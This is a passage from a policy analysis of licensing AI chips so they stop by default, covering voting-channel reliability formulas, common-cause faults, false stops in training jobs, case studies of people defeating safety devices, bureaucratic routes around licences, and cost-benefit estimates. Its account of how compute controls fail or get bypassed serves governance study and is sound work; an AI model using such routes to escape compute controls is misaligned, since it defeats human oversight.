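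An expired certificate may also have caused the Microsoft 365 outage that began on 31 August 2026 and ran into a third day. One reader of a technology blog saw an error message that named an expired internal certificate, according to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-365-Ausfall wegen abgelaufenem Zertifikat* (2026). Microsoft blamed a shared authentication configuration, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft 365 Down?*, which neither confirms nor rules out an expiry. Nobody has published the number of people affected. An outage-tracking site received thousands of reports, but these don't measure the total, as Avcıoğlu (2026) cautions in *Microsoft email services gradually recover after worldwide disruption*.

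An authority can also withdraw permissions that are working properly. In October 2026 the certificate authority GoDaddy revoked 403,643 website certificates. Antipov (2026), in *403 643 сертификата — в мусор*, traces the revocation to an error in the company's documentation. One affected firm told its customers that nobody had compromised the certificates and that the problem was only about compliance, according to a notice copied in Pingoru's *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked* (2026). A chip authority with similar rules might have to stop thousands of lawful chips over a paperwork error.

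Let's Encrypt had a milder version of this problem on 8 May 2026. It stopped issuing certificates for about two and a half hours because two of its new root certificates, which other certificates rely on for their trust, lacked a field that industry policy required, according to Root.cz's *Let's Encrypt pozastavil dočasně vydávání certifikátů kvůli chybě* (2026).

These cases are better evidence of how long such failures last than of how often they happen, since nobody reports certificates that are renewed on time. To estimate a rate, a designer needs failure data for each part and a way to combine that data.

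### How many channels must agree

A shutdown system may have several channels, each of which can signal a stop. Engineers describe the system by how many channels must signal before the machine stops. In a one-of-two system, a signal from either channel is enough, while a two-of-two system requires both.

Suppose each channel develops undetected dangerous failures at a rate D of 0.02 a year. These are faults that would block a needed stop and that nobody notices until the next test. Each channel also trips falsely, meaning it calls for a stop by mistake, at a rate F of 0.1 times a year. Engineers test every channel once a year, so the test interval T is one year. Repairing a channel after a false trip takes eight hours, so the repair time R is 8/8,760, or about 0.0009 years.

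With one channel, a dangerous fault that appears at a random time stays hidden for half a year on average, so the chance that a needed stop fails is DT/2, or 1%. With one of two, the stop fails only if both channels are broken. The chance that both have failed by time t is about (Dt)², which averages (DT)²/3 over the year. With two of two, a fault in either channel blocks the stop, so the chance is DT, twice that of a single channel. With two of three, the stop fails if both channels in any of the three pairs are broken, so the chance is three times (DT)²/3, or (DT)².

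With one of two, false trips happen 2F times a year, because either channel can cause one. With two of two, one channel must trip falsely, which happens 2F times a year, and the other must do the same during the eight-hour repair, which has a chance of FR. The rate is therefore 2F × FR. With two of three, any of the three channels can trip first and either of the others can follow, so the rate is 3F × 2FR.

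| Channels that must agree | Chance that a needed stop fails | False stops a year |
|---|---|---|
| **One of one** | DT/2 = 1% | F = 0.1 |
| **One of two** | (DT)²/3 = 0.013% | 2F = 0.2 |
| **Two of two** | DT = 2% | 2F²R = 0.000018 |
| **Two of three** | (DT)² = 0.04% | 6F²R = 0.000055 |

Adding a second channel reduces either missed stops or false stops but increases the other. Requiring two of three channels to agree before stopping a chip reduces both. Compared with a single channel, it makes missed stops 25 times less likely and cuts false stops from one in ten years to one in about 18,000 years.

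An authority could set up its renewal servers this way, so that a chip needs signatures from any two of three servers to keep running. One failed server then wouldn't stop any chips, and one faulty server that signs everything couldn't keep a chip running if the other two refused to sign. In general, according to Ye, a system that stops when any M of its N channels signal a stop keeps running only while at least N − M + 1 of them don't. In a two-of-three system, it therefore takes two channels to stop the system and two to keep it running.

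The very low rate of false stops depends on repairing the failed channel within eight hours. PTQ's *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024), from a refining-industry magazine, gives formulas that in effect leave it unrepaired until the next annual test. With the same failure rates, those formulas give 0.024 false stops a year for a two-of-three system, or about one every 42 years. Chips should therefore report a missing third signature even though they can run without it.

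### Faults that all the channels share

The formulas so far hold only if channels fail independently. Engineers allow for shared causes by assuming that a fraction β of faults affects every channel at once. If β is 10%, shared faults add βDT/2, or 0.1%, to the chance that a needed stop fails in one-of-two and two-of-three systems. They also add βF, or 0.01 a year, to the rate of false stops in two-of-two and two-of-three systems.

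| Channels that must agree | Chance that a needed stop fails | False stops a year |
|---|---|---|
| **One of one** | 1% | 0.1 |
| **One of two** | 0.11% | 0.2 |
| **Two of two** | 2% | 0.01 |
| **Two of three** | 0.13% | 0.01 |

With shared faults included, the three servers would stop the chips by mistake about once a century. That is ten times less often than one server would, compared with about 1,800 times less often if there were no shared faults. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared faults, so a fourth server would reduce it by almost nothing unless it ran different software in a different place.

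Textbook formulas differ in small terms. Lundteigen and Rausand give a version with 0.19 false stops a year for one of two, because a fault that trips both channels together causes one stop, not two. More usefully, they note that β may differ between the two columns. For example, a stuck valve can't close when it should, but it won't close by mistake either. The usual checklist for estimating β covers missed stops and may not suit false ones.

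In a Microsoft outage in November 2026, redundant servers failed together. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that a software fix in July had introduced a defect into the servers that connect users to their email. The defect had no visible effect for more than three months. On 12 November, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, extra traffic had moved onto the servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) says that this combination would normally have been harmless, but with the defect it made servers unresponsive. Their traffic moved to the remaining servers, and within two hours more than 80% had stopped responding.

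The outage lasted almost 24 hours, partly because waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as they came back. Licence servers could be overwhelmed in the same way. With 1,000 security blocks each, the known chips need 99 million signatures a day, or about 1,150 a second if they spread their requests evenly. If every chip asked within a minute of the servers' return, the servers would have to produce 1.65 million signatures a second. To avoid this, each chip could wait a random time before asking, if its licence had enough time left.

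### Ten thousand ways to stop one chip

Every security block in Petrie's embedded design controls essential logic, so a single block that breaks and stays shut spoils the whole chip's work. A chip with 10,000 blocks therefore has 10,000 times the false-stop rate of a single block.

Suppose the authority accepts false stops on 1% of chips a year. If a chip has 10,000 blocks, each block may fail shut at most 0.01/10,000 times a year, or once in a million years. With 1,000 blocks, the limit is once in 100,000 years. Adding blocks makes the chip harder to tamper with but easier to stop by accident, a pattern Lundteigen and Rausand describe as "the more safe, the more prone to spurious activations".

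A block could run for a million years between failures because it is very small. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on recovering quickly from failures in AI training, gives the typical time between failures of a GPU as 80,000 to 100,000 hours, so roughly 10% fail each year. A block uses 40,000 of an H100's 80 billion transistors. If faults were spread evenly over the transistors, a block would fail about once in 20 million years, and all 10,000 blocks together would stop about 0.05% of chips a year.

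This estimate is encouraging but rough. It leaves out the random-number circuits, which depend on electrical noise, the shared wiring that carries nonces and licences, and design flaws, which could affect every block on every chip. Petrie expects chipmakers to control such flaws with the methods they already use to make other ready-made circuits reliable. That is plausible for ordinary operation, though those circuits aren't normally designed to stop working.

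A chipmaker could test the 1% target directly. If 300 chips ran for a year and no block failed shut, the test would cover three million block-years without a failure, enough for about 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure per million block-years. A one-year test would miss faults that appear only with age, or under conditions the test didn't include, as Microsoft's tests missed its July defect.

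The designer could instead let the chip work around a few dead blocks. If a chip has 1,000 blocks and each fails shut once in 10,000 years on average, the blocks fail ten times too often for the 1% target, and 39% of such chips would stop by mistake within five years. If each chip could keep working after losing any two blocks, only about 1.4% would stop.

The spare blocks would also help an attacker, because the chip can't distinguish a block that broke by itself from one the attacker ruined while trying to disable it. The attacker in the earlier example, who safely disables a block 99 times out of 100, had about a one in 23,000 chance of unlocking a chip with 1,000 blocks. With two spare blocks, the chance is about one in 370. A designer should probably make the blocks more reliable before letting the chip tolerate more broken ones.

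### How one halted chip stops a training job

A large training job spreads one model over thousands of chips, which exchange results after every step. In the usual method, called synchronous training, every chip must be working for any of them to continue. If one fails, they all restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) found in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a training job of that size at Meta has a failure every 18 minutes and takes up to ten minutes to recover. The job has to find a replacement chip, rebuild its connections, reload the checkpoint and run a slow first training step. When recovery takes the full ten minutes, eight of every 18 minutes, or 44%, go to training.

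If all 99,000 known chips in the example fleet worked on one such job, a false-stop rate of 1% a year would halt 990 of them, about one every nine hours. If each halted chip were idle for a day, the fleet would lose 23,760 chip-hours in total. Each halt would also stop the other chips for ten minutes, and those pauses would lose about 16 million chip-hours, or 1.9% of the fleet's annual chip-hours. At Meta's failure rate, the job would already stop about 29,000 times a year, so 990 more stops would add only 3%. A 1% target therefore seems tolerable for training, as long as the stops come one at a time.

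Renewals have to be far more reliable than that. The fleet would renew about three million chip licences a month, so the job would halt about once a month if one in three million renewals failed. Frequent renewal would prevent most of these halts, because a chip whose request fails can try again before its licence expires.

Salpekar and colleagues reduce the damage from chip failures by dividing the chips into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group restarts while the others keep training, which cuts the stall from ten minutes to three and raises productive time to 80%. Smaller groups would also limit the effect of a single false stop.

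A chip that slows down may do more damage than one that stops. In a synchronous job, every chip waits at each step for the slowest one, so if RAND's scheme cut a single chip to 1% of its performance because its licence had expired, 99,000 chips could slow to nearly the same speed. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on software that links chips in large clusters, notes that clean failures are relatively easy to detect, while slowdowns are a harder problem and often last over an hour. Reduced performance might suit a chip working alone, but a chip in a training job should halt and report that its licence has expired.

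Wrong answers are even harder to trace. If a security block shut mid-calculation and the chip kept running, the errors could spread to the rest of the model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty GPUs in training, cites Meta's finding that such silent errors interrupted one 54-day run six times. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted numbers to seven servers, and finding each cause took between several hours and several days. In one case the damage had reached 32 of the model's two trillion parameters. This is another reason for the chip to check every block's allowance before each step, since a clean stop would set the job back only about ten minutes.

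These recovery methods assume that most of the chips still work. Meta keeps a few GPUs on standby to replace failed ones, and under a licensing system the standby chips would need current licences too. If a server fault or a mistaken order stopped a whole building, the standby chips would probably stop too, and the job could not resume until the authority fixed the problem.

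## Why operators disable safety devices that stop work too often

A false stop wastes working time, and it can also persuade somebody to switch the safety device off. Engineers call this operator defeat. Nobody is known to have run a fleet of licensed chips, so the evidence on why people defeat safety devices comes from factories, an oil rig, a radiation machine and a railway.

### When a bypass pays

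Suppose a safety device stops work f times a year, each stop lasts t hours, and the person in charge values an hour of work at v. Let c be the total drawbacks of bypassing the device, including the effort, the risk of punishment and any danger the person takes seriously. The person benefits from a bypass when f × t × v is greater than c.

Frequent false stops raise f, slow restarts raise t and production pressure raises v. A manager who ignores disabled devices lowers c. This is an untested way of sorting the evidence, but it separates causes that need different remedies.

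The downtime from false stops depends on how long each recovery takes. If a training job used all 99,000 known chips, and each chip had a false-stop rate of 1% a year, ten-minute recoveries would stall the job for 165 hours a year. If the job had to wait an hour for a new licence each time, the same number of false stops would stall it for 990 hours, or 11% of the year.

### Production pressure and German machine guards

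German accident insurers suspected that workers often disabled the guards on machines, for example by bridging the switch that stops a machine when its door opens. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) investigated how often this happened and why.

A study of bypassed protective devices began with a short questionnaire on metalworking firms. According to DGUV, the insurers' federation, 940 people completed it, about 65% of them inspectors or company safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that people had bypassed almost 37% of protective devices, permanently or temporarily. The company safety specialists put the share at just under a third. *Machine safety* (2012), published by KAN, a German body that works on safety standards, presents the 37% as a finding of the study, but it is an average of respondents' opinions, and nobody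 counted the machines.

The second part looked at real machines. Inspectors filled in a detailed form whenever they found a bypassed device or a worker pointed one out, and they collected 202 forms. The sample is good for learning why and how people bypass devices, but it includes no machines with working guards for comparison, and it probably favours bypasses that are easy to see.

Most of the bypassed machines were fairly new, with 58% built in 1995 or later. A bypass took about 12 minutes on average, so bypassing a guard that delays a worker by one minute a day would make up that time in 12 working days. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown the workers how to do the bypass.

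Respondents to the short questionnaire mostly cited time as the reason people bypass guards. Faster work made up 22% of the answers, pressure of time or performance 14%, and higher output 7%. Convenience was also a common answer, but false stops were not, so the study is much better evidence about production pressure and awkward guards than about false stops.

Nearly 60% of the forms recorded that the firm tolerated bypassing, and 14% that it expected operators to do it. Operators also rated the risk from the bypass lower than inspectors did, at an average of 2.53 on a scale from one to six, compared with 4.23. Accidents had happened on about 27 of the machines, though the bypass did not necessarily cause all of them.

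### False alarms on Deepwater Horizon

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers. Mike Williams, its chief electronics technician, told investigators that the rig's general alarm had been "inhibited". He said managers didn't want false alarms to wake the crew at night (Claims Journal, 2010). The alarm had been set this way for a year, according to PBS's *Oil rig alarm system was disabled before explosion, technician says*.

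An inhibited detector still reported gas or fire to a control panel, but no alarm sounded. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled* reports that Williams, the technician, told his supervisors about this setting and that they said it should stay that way. Transocean, the rig's owner, replied that crew members had heard alarms and that an inspection that April had found no inhibited gas detectors except those being serviced. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* defends inhibiting detectors in places such as cabins, where shower steam can trigger a smoke sensor.

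Inhibiting the alarms may not have changed the outcome. The US Coast Guard (2011) found that someone had to sound the general alarm by hand in any case. Several gas alarms reached the control room, but nobody there used the emergency shutdown on the running engines, and the crew had no training or procedures on when to do so. The case is good evidence that false alarms lead people to silence a safety device, but weaker evidence that silencing it led to deaths. It also concerns alarms that woke people up, rather than devices that stopped the drilling.

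An audit seven months before the explosion found that the fire and gas panel in the drillers' cabin had several faults and an active override, which together left the system inoperable. The driller and assistant driller on duty did not know this.

### Slow restarts and the Therac-25

DGUV's institute for occupational safety surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety specialists. According to DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, 63% of them named finding and clearing faults as one of the tasks for which people most often bypass guards, and more than half named setting up a machine. Workers doing these tasks need to watch the machine move, but it stops when they open the guard. The 2006 study found that for 30% to 40% of the machines whose guards people had bypassed for set-up or automatic running, there was no safe way to do the job with the guard working.

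The Therac-25, a Canadian machine that treated cancer with radiation, shows the danger of making a restart as easy as possible. It gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the best-known investigation in 1993.

The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine had two kinds of stop. A "treatment suspend" required the operator to reset the whole machine, but after a "treatment pause" the operator could continue by pressing one key, up to five times before a reset was required. The pauses were frequent and nearly always harmless. One therapist reported about 40 low-dose faults on some days, and an operator involved in one accident testified that she had become insensitive to the error messages.

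At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a radiation therapy machine paused after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, and this repeated until the machine suspended treatment after the fifth pause. The manufacturer later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. A normal single dose is about 200.

Nobody had disabled anything, and the operator used the restart as designed. Her colleagues and others like them had learned from hundreds of harmless pauses that pressing the key was the right response. Fast restarts make people less likely to remove a safety device, but when the device often stops work for no reason, fast restarts also make people less likely to ask why it stopped.

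A chip that halts should therefore report why. It can safely resend a request automatically if the request was lost on the network, but retrying should not clear the stop if the authority has refused a licence or a security block has detected a disturbance.

### The pedal at Waterfall

On 31 January 2003, a passenger train from Sydney overturned near Waterfall in New South Wales while travelling at about 117 km/h on a curve with a speed limit of 60 km/h. The driver and six passengers died. The official inquiry found that the driver had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest, according to a summary by Research Data Australia.

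The train had a dead-man pedal that should have cut the power and applied the brakes when the driver collapsed, but the weight of his legs held it down. He weighed about 118 kg. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* describes tests with police volunteers of the same build, first in a simulator and then on a moving train. Anyone over 110 kg who sat with both feet forward on the pedal kept it set without trying. The pedals that investigators measured took 84 to 96 newtons to set, but did not release until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons.

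The railway had known about the flaw in the pedal for years. A driving instructor reported it in November 1988, and the manufacturer conceded in 1991 that the pedal could theoretically fail to stop a train if the driver weighed over 115 kg. Routine inspections would not have revealed the flaw, because the engineer pressed the pedal until a light came on, which confirmed that a train could run but did not test whether the pedal would stop it. An authority could make the same mistake by testing only whether chips accept valid licences.

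Drivers also held the pedal down on purpose. Some told investigators they knew of colleagues who wedged the stick of a signal flag between the desk and the pedal. Investigators examined a random sample of 29 carriages and found matching wear marks in every one. If the sample was truly random, they could be about 95% confident that at least 90% of the fleet had such marks. It's impossible to tell from the marks how many drivers did this or how often, and some marks may have come from maintenance staff. In eight carriages somebody had added a gum-like substance, apparently to stop the stick from slipping.

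Nothing in the investigation's findings suggests that the driver had wedged the pedal that morning. The pedal failed because it could not detect whether the driver was working or unconscious. The wedges are evidence that drivers defeated the device, but probably not because of false stops. Drivers had complained that it gave them injuries similar to repetitive strain. Investigators also found that the railway had come to put punctuality first, often at the expense of safety, but they did not show that this led drivers to wedge the pedal.

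A vigilance system would have been harder to defeat. It warns a driver who has done nothing for a set time, then applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond. A study for the inquiry concluded that a vigilance system already in use on other trains would have prevented the accident. It would also have interrupted drivers more often, and people learn to evade that sort of demand.

### What seems to reduce bypassing

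None of these studies changed a device or a rule and then measured bypassing before and after. The closest is the German follow-up survey, which compares different respondents' estimates.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| **Movable guards, such as interlocked doors** | 45.4% of respondents say people bypass them often or constantly |
| **Devices that don't block the work, such as light barriers** | 14.9% say so |
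| **Firms where a manager knew of a bypass** | 33% of machines bypassed, 10.9% permanently |
| **Firms where no manager did** | 22.9% of machines bypassed, 5.7% permanently |

The difference between guards supports the idea that people leave a device alone if it rarely gets in their way. But according to the 2006 study, light barriers are usually also harder to bypass with simple tools, so part of the difference may come from c in the sum above rather than from lost time. The comparison between firms is weaker evidence. Tolerant managers may encourage bypassing, but managers are also more likely to know about bypassing where it is more common.

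DGUV estimates that people had bypassed protective devices on 27.2% of machines. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 37%, because the earlier survey asked about protective devices rather than machines and covered fewer industries. In woodworking and metalworking, the closest match to the earlier survey, the figure was 29.6%. More than half of the respondents thought that bypassing had declined in the previous ten years, which is some support for a real fall. Even so, EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) gives an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from bypassed devices.

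Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, written with the German accident insurers, blames most bypassing on machines whose protection doesn't suit the way people have to use them. He and KAN favour removing the reason for the bypass, for example by adding a slow mode in which a worker can safely watch the machine with the guard open. That seems right where the device gets in the way of legitimate work, but it would not help against an owner who wants to do what the device prevents.

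Two other remedies, making bypasses visible and making them temporary, have no measured effect in these studies, but the cases give good reasons for both. About 5% of the operators in the 2006 forms did not know that their machine had a bypassed guard, like the drillers who did not know about the override. In more than two thirds of the cases where workers had bypassed a guard for one special task, they left it bypassed when the machine returned to automatic running. An override that ended by itself would have restored those guards.

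### Bypasses that look like ordinary administration

The following claims about licensed chips are inferences from these other industries. An owner can't disable a chip's security block by wedging it with a stick, and attacking it may take a laboratory. It is easier to email the authority and ask for a more convenient arrangement. The authority may want one too, because its staff have to answer complaints each time chips stop.

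Four such arrangements seem likely, and each could begin with a reasonable request:

| Arrangement | How it might begin | What 1,000 refused chips could still do |
|---|---|---|
| **Very long licences** | A cable cut stops a data centre, and the authority extends licences to a year | Up to 8.8 million chip-hours |
| **Signing in bulk in advance** | The signing office closes for a holiday, so it issues 90 one-day licences at once | Up to 2.2 million chip-hours, counting the licence already in use |
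| **Automatic approval** | Staff can't keep up with requests, so the server signs all of them | No limit until somebody intervenes |
| **Permanent exemptions** | A hospital asks never to be stopped again | No limit |

With ordinary one-day licences, the figure would be 24,000 chip-hours. None of the four cases involves a forged signature or an altered circuit, so tamper detection would find nothing wrong. Every chip would still pass its licence check, just as the pedal light still came on in the carriages with the worn desks.

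Automatic approval is most like the flag stick, which pressed the pedal even if the driver was unconscious, because a server that signs everything renews licences even if no official is paying attention. Signing in advance works only in Petrie's firmware design, though owners could build up a similar reserve in the embedded design if nobody capped the allowance.

Exemptions could do the most damage because they accumulate. If the authority exempted 1% of the known chips each year and never withdrew an exemption, 4,950 chips would be exempt after five years, nearly five times the number of diverted chips that justified the licences. A smuggler could also ask for an exemption and give a reason as convincing as the hospital's.

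Owners have less reason to disable kill signals than dead-man switches, because kill signals don't interrupt normal work. But staff could still disable them because of false alarms, as the crew did with alarms on Deepwater Horizon. If the daily status request set off false security warnings at a data centre, for example, a technician might block it, and the same rule might later block a real stop order.

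A chip's owner has less reason to tolerate a licence than a factory worker does a machine guard, because the guard protects the worker who bypasses it and the licence does not protect the owner. But a worker can bridge a switch alone in 12 minutes, while an owner who wants a year-long licence needs someone at the authority to agree, which leaves a record.

### Overrides that end by themselves

An authority that refuses every exception would probably have to back down after the first hospital outage. It could instead offer short licences as overrides. If a storm cuts off a hospital with 500 chips, two officials could sign a 72-hour licence that names the chips and gives the reason, and the authority would publish the number of overrides in force. This override would cover at most 36,000 chip-hours, while a permanent exemption for the rest of the chips' five-year life could cover nearly 22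 million.

In the embedded design, the officials would need the nonces before they could sign, so the hospital would have to set up a second route for messages in advance. If nobody could deliver the override in a storm, the hospital would again have a reason to ask for an exemption.

The record of overrides would also help find faults. If one site needs three overrides in a month, the authority should repair its connection or openly lengthen its licences, within the delay it has decided to accept. If many sites need overrides, the licence length is probably wrong for the whole fleet. The authority should also track how long overrides last, since renewing a 72-hour licence every three days for a year amounts to an exemption.

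## What it costs when chips stop by default

An override can end a false stop early, but the owner still loses the work the chips would have done before the override arrived. Designing a dead-man switch, building it into the chips and issuing the licences also cost money when nothing goes wrong, and different people bear these costs.

| Cost | Who pays | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| **Idle chips** | Chip owners | At every false stop |
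| **Lost training progress** | AI developers | At false stops that come without warning |
| **Interrupted services** | The owners' customers | At false stops of chips that serve customers |
| **Licence administration** | The authority and chip owners | All the time |
| **Chip area and engineering** | Chipmakers | Before the first sale |
| **Lost sales** | Chipmakers | When buyers distrust the authority |

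A kill signal also needs engineers, staff and buyers' trust, so when an authority compares it with a dead-man switch, only the extra cost of licences matters.

### The rent on idle chips

Rent is a convenient measure of what an hour on a chip is worth. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the price of Nvidia's H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November. At $3, a day's use of the example fleet is worth 100,000 × 24 × $3, or $7.2 million. The authority wants only the 1,000 diverted chips to stop, so wrongly stopping the other 99,000 costs about $7.1 million a day.

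That price is for the H100, an older chip. Newer chips cost more, and even the H100's price depends on the measure used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of completed rentals with the median of 36 advertised rates. The cloud company Nebius charges more than either, according to a customer notice described in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

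| Chip and price | Per hour | One day for 99,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| **H100, completed rentals, mid-October** | $2.74 | $6.5 million |
| **H100, late November** | $2.95 | $7.0 million |
| **H100, median advertised rate, mid-October** | $3.53 | $8.4 million |
| **H100, Nebius on-demand rate from October** | $4.50 | $10.7 million |
| **H200, late November** | $6.88 | $16.3 million |
| **B200, late November** | $9.52 | $22.6 million |
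| **B300, late November** | $10.85 | $25.8 million |

The index of completed rentals gives more weight to large deals, so it is probably the best guide to what a fleet of H100s is worth.

An H100 rented for just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and nearly $3 by August, according to *Какая амортизация GPU* (2026), so the same day-long false shutdown would have cost about $4.7 million at the start of the year. Two reports of data cited by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz give different figures for the rise in H100 rents. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35%, and *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54%. The latter adds that rents had first fallen to about 23% below their January level.

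An owner saves a little on electricity while chips are idle. For a chip that drew one kilowatt at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the owner would save 10 cents an hour, or about 3% of a $3 hourly rent. An owner with spare capacity could recover much more of the loss. If the chips were normally busy 70% of the time, the owner could make up a lost day in a little over two days, provided the work could wait.

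### Why customers can lose more than the rent

When work can't wait, losing a service can cost far more than the service itself, as Microsoft's email outage of November 2026 shows. A firm might pay $15 a month for each employee's email, or about 50 cents a day. If an employee who costs $40 an hour lost half an hour of work on the day of the outage, the firm lost $20, or 40 times what it paid for that day's email. These figures are illustrative, but the same reasoning applies to chips. A customer rents a chip because the work is worth more than the rent, and a sudden stop also leaves the customer paying staff who can't work.

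Customers could reduce their losses by renting other chips, but this would be difficult if a large fleet stopped by mistake. If 99,000 chips stopped at once, their users would all look for replacements on the same day, in a market where rents were already rising.

The cost therefore depends on what the chips are doing. If 40% of the 99,000 chips served customers who lost ten times the rent, and stopping the rest cost only the rent, a one-day mistaken shutdown would cost 4.6 times the total rent, or about $33 million.

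### Saving work before the chips halt

A training job that saves a checkpoint every two hours loses an hour of work on average when it stops without warning.

Suppose the 99,000 chips run 99 training jobs of 1,000 chips each, and all of them stop without warning. The jobs lose 99,000 chip-hours of progress, worth about $297,000. Chips with expiring licences can avoid most of this loss because they track how much of their allowance is left. If they sent a warning and each job spent five minutes saving its work just before the licences ran out, the loss would be 8,250 chip-hours, or about $25,000.

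| Length of the false stop | Cost without a warning | Cost with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| **30 minutes** | $446,000 | $173,000 |
| **One day** | $7.4 million | $7.2 million |

Saving work before chips stop cuts the cost of a half-hour stop by 61%, but it cuts the cost of a day-long stop by less than 4%, because nearly all of that cost is idle time. Saving work is still cheap enough that every licensed chip should give a warning before it stops.

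A kill signal could give the owner time to save the model only if the authority built in a delay. A five-minute delay would let the owner save a newer copy, but it would also let a dangerous system run for five more minutes. Allowing the newer copy concedes little, since the owner already has the last regular checkpoint, but the extra time might matter if an AI system is attacking other computers.

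### Administration, chip area and engineering

Petrie expected in 2024 that chip owners would only occasionally need to file reports and enter licences, and that software could handle most of this work. Most AI chips belong to large companies that can cope with such paperwork. The authority would still need people to investigate suspicious requests and answer owners whose chips have stopped. If it employed 30 people at $250,000 each and spent $2.5 million a year on computers, it would cost roughly $10 million a year.

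That money may be hard to get. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, as chronically underfunded and understaffed. An authority this short of money and staff would be slow to correct false stops.

In Burga's figures, 1,700 H100s cost $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. If putting 10,000 of Petrie's security blocks on each chip raised its price by 0.5%, in line with their share of the chip, the increase would be $125.

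Engineering is a one-off cost, so its effect on the price of a chip depends on how many are sold. If 100 engineers at $400,000 a year worked on the mechanism for four years, the longest time in the CNAS estimate, the cost would be $160 million. That is $160 per chip if the chipmaker sold a million chips and $1,600 if it sold 100,000. With the security blocks included, the price would rise by about 1% in the first case and 7% in the second.

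Chipmakers might do some of this work anyway. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) argues that research on securing such mechanisms would also help AI developers protect their models from theft.

A licence check that slowed the chips would cost more than one that took up space. Ansari notes that nobody has established how much performance a chip would lose if a flexHEG passed all its traffic through a second processor. If the 99,000 known chips ran 1% slower, their owners would lose the work of 990 chips, worth about $26 million a year. That is more than they would lose if all the chips were stopped by mistake for three days.

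### When a licence is worth its cost

A licence pays for itself when the yearly chance of needing a stop that a kill signal would miss, multiplied by the harm avoided, exceeds the yearly cost of false stops and administration. If P is the chance, H the harm, S the cost of false stops and A the cost of administration, the rule is:

P × H > S + A, or P > (S + A) / H

If the 99,000 chips are wrongly stopped for one day every two years, the average cost is $3.6 million a year. If the harm avoided is $10 billion, the licence is worth having when P is above about 0.036% a year, or one chance in 2,800, ignoring administrative costs.

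Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Changed assumption | Yearly cost | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | $3.6 million | 0.036% |
| **One false day every ten years** | $0.7 million | 0.007% |
| **One false day a month** | $86 million | 0.86% |
| **B200 chips at $9.52 an hour** | $11.3 million | 0.11% |
| **False stops cost ten times the rent** | $36 million | 0.36% |
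| **Administration costs $10 million** | $13.6 million | 0.14% |
| **The harm avoided is $1 billion** | $3.6 million | 0.36% |
| **The harm avoided is $100 billion** | $3.6 million | 0.0036% |

Administration could easily cost more than false stops. But if the authority licensed a million chips for the same $10 million, the example fleet's share would be about $1 million, and the break-even chance would fall to 0.046%.

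Combining several unfavourable assumptions changes the answer far more. With B200 rents, false stops that cost ten times the rent, one day of false stops a year and $10 million for administration, the yearly cost is $236 million. The licence would then need to prevent a $10 billion disaster about once in 42 years to pay for itself. At the other extreme, with $100 billion of harm and one day of false stops every ten years, a one in 140,000 chance each year of preventing the disaster would be enough, but nobody can estimate the chance of a new kind of disaster that precisely.

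P is also much smaller than the chance of an AI emergency. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an emergency on this scale, a kill signal fails in a fifth of them, and the authority refuses the right chips in time in half of those. P is then 0.1%, which is high enough to justify the cost of false stops, but not that cost plus $10 million for administration. H must likewise count only the harm that stopping these chips would prevent, since a group that lost its chips might rent others.

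The calculation leaves out the rare but most expensive event, losing the only licence key for chips with permanently wired keys. With 99,000 chips at $25,000 each and a 1% chance of loss a year, this adds $25 million to the average yearly cost, about seven times the cost of the false days. If any two of three regulators could sign, the chance would fall to the 0.03% calculated earlier and the added cost to about $0.7 million. An authority should therefore fix its key arrangements before it spends much on reducing short outages.

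It could also license fewer chips. If only the 10,000 chips sold to the riskiest buyers needed licences, false stops would cost about $360,000 a year, and the break-even chance would fall to 0.0036%. This works only if most of the diverted chips come from those buyers.

Even when the total benefit exceeds the total cost, chip owners may be worse off, because they pay for false stops while the benefit is spread across the public. The authority could pay owners the rent for each false stop, which would cost it an average of $3.6 million a year in the basic example. This would give the authority a direct reason to prevent mistakes, but it would not cover the losses of the owners' customers.

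### The Center for Data Innovation's objection

Castro, in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, responds to the January 2024 reports by CNAS and RAND. Despite the title, its main target is offline licensing. Castro makes four economic arguments:

1. The mechanism would impose considerable costs on US chipmakers, making their products less competitive and computing more expensive worldwide.
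2. Buyers at home and abroad would worry that the US government could shut down their computers on its own.
3. Export controls already send revenue to foreign competitors that US firms could have spent on research, and licensing would make this worse.
4. Customers would get nothing of value in return.

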